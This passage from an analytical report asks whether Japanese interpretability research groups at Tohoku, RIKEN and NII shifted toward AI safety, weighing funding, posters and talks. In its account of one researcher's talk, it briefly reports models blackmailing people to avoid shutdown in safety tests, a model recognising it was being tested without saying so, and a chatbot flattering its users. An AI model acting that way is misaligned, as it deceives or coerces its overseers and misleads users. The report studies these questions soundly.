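Two other projects are about attacks or misuse. Daiki Shiono, who co-wrote the attention-sink study, also worked on a benchmark for typographic attacks, in which misleading words in an image cause a model to misread it. Inui co-wrote a study, led by a researcher at the newspaper company Asahi Shimbun, on making language model output easier to detect. Both titles refer to a practical risk more directly than any title on model internals does. But these risks come from people who misuse or attack AI, not from a system with its own goals.

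### Funders and safety organizations

The funding doesn't suggest a safety motive either. Kobayashi and colleagues acknowledge support for the 2020 paper from a Japan Society for the Promotion of Science (JSPS) grant and a joint program of RIKEN AIP and Tohoku University. JSPS also helped fund the 2024 paper, as did two programs of the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), CREST and ACT-X. None of these exists specifically to fund AI safety.

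The CREST grant is almost certainly the one Inui has led since 2020, in a JST program on technologies for "trusted AI systems". The project aims to build AI that can explain its decisions in words and help people make their own. Inui connects this goal with research on model internals in the project's report for fiscal 2024, *知識と推論に基づいて言語で説明できる AI システム* ("AI systems that can explain themselves in language, based on knowledge and reasoning"). Checking whether an explanation is faithful requires knowing what happens inside the model. Inui cites the studies on birth years, numerical comparisons and distractors as progress toward this.

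So the group had funding to make AI trustworthy well before 2023. However, the CREST report dates from long after the grant began, and it doesn't show that Inui already planned in 2020 to study hidden states for this purpose. RIKEN AIP was also using the language of trust by January 2022, when it began a seminar series called "TrustML" that had held 90 sessions by March 2025 (RIKEN AIP, 2025).

The same birth-year study is justified differently in two places. In the CREST report its stated purpose is faithful explanation, and on the 2025 poster it is listed under safety, fairness and trustworthiness. Both justifications could be true, since one result can serve several goals, but they are poor evidence of the original motive.

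From January to March 2025, the team also ran a project on ABCI 3.0, a Japanese supercomputer for AI. In the project summary, *Towards Interpretable Foundation Models*, Inui explains that Transformers' internal processes are hard to understand and that separately trained sparse autoencoders have low "internal validity". The team therefore developed a similar component that can be inserted into the model, an approach close to that of the TopK language models. The team gave a technical reason for this work, better interpretability, around the time it put safety on its poster.

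Also in March 2025, Heinzerling, Yokoi and Kobayashi gave a tutorial titled "Internal Mechanisms of Language Models: Analysis and Interpretation" (RIKEN AIP, 2025) at Japan's main NLP conference. The title doesn't mention safety, and evidently it didn't need to for an audience of NLP researchers.

There is little sign of contact with AI safety organizations. The Tohoku NLP Group's news from July to September 2025 and from March 2026 onward mentions neither the Technical AI Safety Conference in Tokyo nor Japan's AI Safety Institute, a government body founded in 2024. The closest item is an April 2026 guest lecture on safe and privacy-preserving AI by two speakers from the company Acompany. This is only weak evidence that there was no contact, because the news consists mostly of accepted papers, awards and talks, and could easily omit an advisory role or one member's visit to a conference.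 The news from these periods also leaves out most of 2024 and 2025.

### Two other Japanese groups

A comparison with two other Japanese cases shows that motive is hard to infer from the choice of methods. The National Institute of Informatics in Tokyo has a center that develops the LLM-jp models, and one of the center's working groups studies the principles by which language models work and learn. Oseki leads the group, and one of his two deputies, Masaru Isonuma, also has a post at Tohoku.

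In his slides from November 2025, Oseki names interpretability, generalizability and efficiency as problems with language models. He says he set up the group partly because the center was putting less effort into understanding models than into building them, and because the tuning and evaluation group had too many tasks. The new group also aims to give researchers a place to discuss these questions scientifically and freely. The only mention of risk is in an excerpt from an American paper, reproduced on one slide. By the categories above, the group has no safety aim.

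One of Oseki's main examples is the bilingual study by Inaba and colleagues, which also appears on the RIKEN poster under safety, fairness and trustworthiness. Oseki, Isonuma, Heinzerling and Inui all co-wrote the study, so even co-authors can present the same paper with different aims.

The other case is Minegishi, a doctoral student at the University of Tokyo. In a March 2026 talk, *解釈可能性で切り拓く信頼できるAIの設計論* (roughly, "Designing trustworthy AI through interpretability"), he argues that people know what problems a language model solves but not how it solves them, and calls this an AI safety issue. His main argument is that testing outputs isn't enough. An April 2025 update made ChatGPT flatter its users and encourage impulsive behavior. OpenAI had tested the update before release, but the problem was discovered only through users' reports.

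Minegishi also discusses misalignment directly. He describes research in which a small amount of additional training on code led a model to suggest murder or poison, and safety tests in which models blackmailed people to avoid being shut down. As an example of what interpretability can add, he cites Anthropic's examination of Claude Sonnet 4.5's internals before its release, which found that the model could recognize a test without mentioning this in its output.

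This is the only Japanese document discussed here that belongs in the misalignment category. Classifying it by its title, which includes "trustworthy AI", would have put it under bias or trust, so a count based on titles can understate concern about safety.

Even so, safety is only one of Minegishi's reasons for studying models' internals. He also uses interpretability to explain why models claim that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, and says it has inspired new model designs. He says Chinese companies in particular often use it to improve models rather than to make them safer. Speaking partly to businesses, he asked how much explanation their clients need and acknowledged that safeguards outside the model are often sufficient.

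Oseki and Minegishi both present sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and activation patching. Researchers at Tohoku and RIKEN also use two of these methods. The spread of such methods in Japan is therefore evidence of interest in mechanistic interpretability, but not of concern about misaligned AI.

Minegishi is connected to RIKEN as a trainee in Yanaka's team and as Cho's co-author on the prize-winning survey. People close to the Tohoku and RIKEN groups therefore have concerns about AI safety, but this doesn't show that the groups share them.

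### A real turn or new wording

The best argument for a real shift toward safety is that the use of language models changed between the two descriptions. In 2020, BERT was mainly a tool for researchers and engineers. By 2025, millions of people were asking language models for advice, and Inui's team began its mission statement with the challenges this had created. If a team becomes concerned about safety, one would expect its mission statement to change before its research, because rewriting a poster takes a day and new experiments take a year or more. The sycophancy study of 2026 fits this pattern, since its goal is to control an undesirable behavior as well as explain it.

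Funding could explain why the team talks about trust, since the word was already in the name of the JST program in 2020. It explains the later appearance of "safety" less convincingly. If the team had adopted that word to please funders, it should be prominent in the grant reports, but there Inui writes about faithful explanations and interpretable models, and "safety" appears instead on a poster for a general audience.

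Fashion better explains the wording. "Mechanistic" and "safety" are in the same sentence on the 2025 poster, and researchers at Anthropic had connected the two since 2021. A team that adopts the name "mechanistic interpretability" can easily adopt the usual justification with it. This would explain why the sentence stayed the same for two years while the studies below it changed, and why none of those studies has safety as its stated motivation. The team may still have been sincere, since researchers often learn from another field why their own results might matter.

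New colleagues may explain some of the change in topics. Inui is the only researcher from the 2020 paper who also worked on the studies of sycophancy and false beliefs. Ayana Niwa, who led the work on false beliefs, was in 2025 at MBZUAI, where Inui has his main post. Kobayashi continued to study the mechanics of attention, most recently attention sinks. The group's output could therefore move closer to safety without any researcher's motives changing.

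These explanations predict different future work. If the safety wording mostly follows fashion, the group would probably keep studying how models represent numbers, grammar and entities, and add a sentence about safety to the introduction of each paper. If the group has begun to choose its research out of concern for safety, some experiments would probably address a specific danger, such as testing whether a probe can detect that a model is deliberately giving a false answer. The group already has most of the methods for such a study.
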